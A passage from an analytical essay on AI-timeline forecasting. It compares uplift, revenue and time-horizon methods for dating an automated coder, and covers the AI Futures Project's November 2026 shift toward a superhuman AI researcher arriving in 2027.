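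The group prefers this method mainly because it is clearer what uplift would correspond to an automated coder than what revenue or time horizon would. The full model puts that uplift at 32 instead of 20, but using 32 in the simple version delays the date by less than four months. By comparison, a tenfold difference in the revenue threshold moves the date by 15 months. Revenue is also a less direct measure of coding ability, since Anthropic earns money from all kinds of office work.

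But the uplift method's starting point is much less certain than Anthropic's run rate, which is known to within a few billion dollars. A METR study found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The simple version of the method gives May 2029 if uplift starts at 1.2 and September 2027 if it starts at 4. This 20-month range is wider than the range from the revenue thresholds.

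The doubling time is uncertain too. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed doubled about every two months. After correcting for an unusually strong model, the group gets about 3.5 months. But the two surveys aren't very comparable, because the first figure is a median among the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression was that uplift was growing more slowly.

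Uplift still seems better than revenue for forecasting when coding will be automated, because better surveys or experiments could narrow the range for its starting value. More accurate financial accounts wouldn't help determine what level of revenue corresponds to an automated coder.

### When revenue misjudges capability

A lab's revenue can change a lot while its models stay the same. The fit adds 15 points for each tenfold rise in revenue, so some ordinary business decisions would appear in it as changes in capability.

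| Business change | Revenue | What the fit infers |
|---|---|---|
| The lab doubles the compute for customers and sells all of it at the same price | Doubles | 4.5 points of progress, or nearly 4 months |
| The lab halves its prices and sells the same amount | Halves | A loss of 4.5 points |
| The lab deducts partners' fees from its sales, as OpenAI does | Falls by 17% | A loss of 1.2 points, or 1 month |

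None of these would ruin a forecast by itself. A lab could cause a larger error by moving compute from research to customers, because its revenue would rise while its research slowed.

Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* argues that if AI progress stopped tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people adopted existing models. It suggests that if the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI passed $300 billion a year and capabilities then froze in August 2027, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. One lab could therefore conceivably reach a $1 trillion revenue threshold without building an automated coder.

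Withholding a model causes the opposite error. Suppose a lab has been selling its best models as soon as they are ready, then keeps for itself a model that is 10 points better. Its revenue reflects only the older model, so the fit puts the lab eight months behind its true position. This error arises only when the gap between internal and released models widens, because the historical fit already accounts for a constant gap.

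In *AI 2027*, the gap widens just as OpenBrain gets its automated coder. If OpenBrain's annualized revenue grew 3.1 times a year, Dean's rate, from $50 billion at the end of 2026, it would reach $1 trillion in August 2029. A forecaster using $1 trillion as the threshold would date the automated coder more than two and a half years too late. A much lower threshold would give the right date, but only someone who already knew when OpenBrain built its coder could choose it.

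Real labs may be moving in that direction. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are unreleased, so customers aren't yet paying for them. The models may still raise revenue indirectly by helping staff build better products.

### Three methods and one forecaster

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods "independently" gave him basically the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the parameters without first working out what dates they would produce.

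The agreement among the three dates is some evidence, but weaker than three separate measurements would be. All three methods use the same model of how fast AI improves, so an error in that model would move all three dates together. The measures also overlap, because an AI that is better at long programming tasks will tend to score higher on time horizon, speed up engineers and attract paying customers. In addition, one person guessed the endpoints. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried not to look at results first. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

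The forecasters' final estimates for the automated coder, which assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, were far apart:

| | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

If the methods determined the date, people who used the same ones should have reached closer dates. Some of the difference comes from adjustments made outside the model. Lifland, for example, moved his dates later to allow for unknown model errors and a possible shortage of training data. Even so, a median gap of more than two years suggests that Kokotajlo's three dates agree partly because they all reflect his view of AI progress.

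Kokotajlo also mentions a fourth estimate, in which the automated coder arrives in mid-2027 if events continue at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in early 2028 if they continue at 60%. This estimate isn't independent of the other methods either, because revenue and research speed-up are among the measures used to calculate the pace.

The August changes were small. Kokotajlo's median had been mid-2028 in April, and Lifland's had been mid-2030.

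### The November update

On November 10, less than three months later, the group moved its forecasts much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. With AI at that level, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030, according to thezvi. The milestone is more demanding than the automated coder, so the change is larger than it appears from the dates alone.

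The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. The group estimated from it that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

Revenue isn't among the methods that Lifland and colleagues list for the new forecast:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
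|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in staff productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
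| The August model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Revenue may have had a small indirect influence through the August model, which used it in one of three methods for estimating when the automated coder would arrive. But matching METR's estimate meant discarding more than 96% of Kokotajlo's simulated futures, so little of the original forecast can have remained.

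If the group had relied on revenue, it would have moved its forecast slightly later. Anthropic's run rate rose by about a quarter between the end of July and the end of October, a rate of 2.4-fold growth a year. Restarting the calculation from $81 billion, with sixfold growth and a $1 trillion threshold, gives late March 2028, compared with early February using the July figure. Meanwhile, the productivity that Anthropic's staff reported had doubled within a few months, according to The Indian Express. The two measures may differ because staff were using models that customers couldn't buy, or because they overestimated how much those models helped.

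thezvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks that many people should have changed their minds months before METR's report, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going.

Naam disagrees more fundamentally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favor tidy tasks with checkable answers and that company data on real research work show much slower progress. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, since Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed, while METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Naam and METR could both be right if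 Anthropic is well ahead internally. If it isn't, Naam's criticism also applies to the revenue method, because that method uses a benchmark score to predict when the automated coder will arrive.
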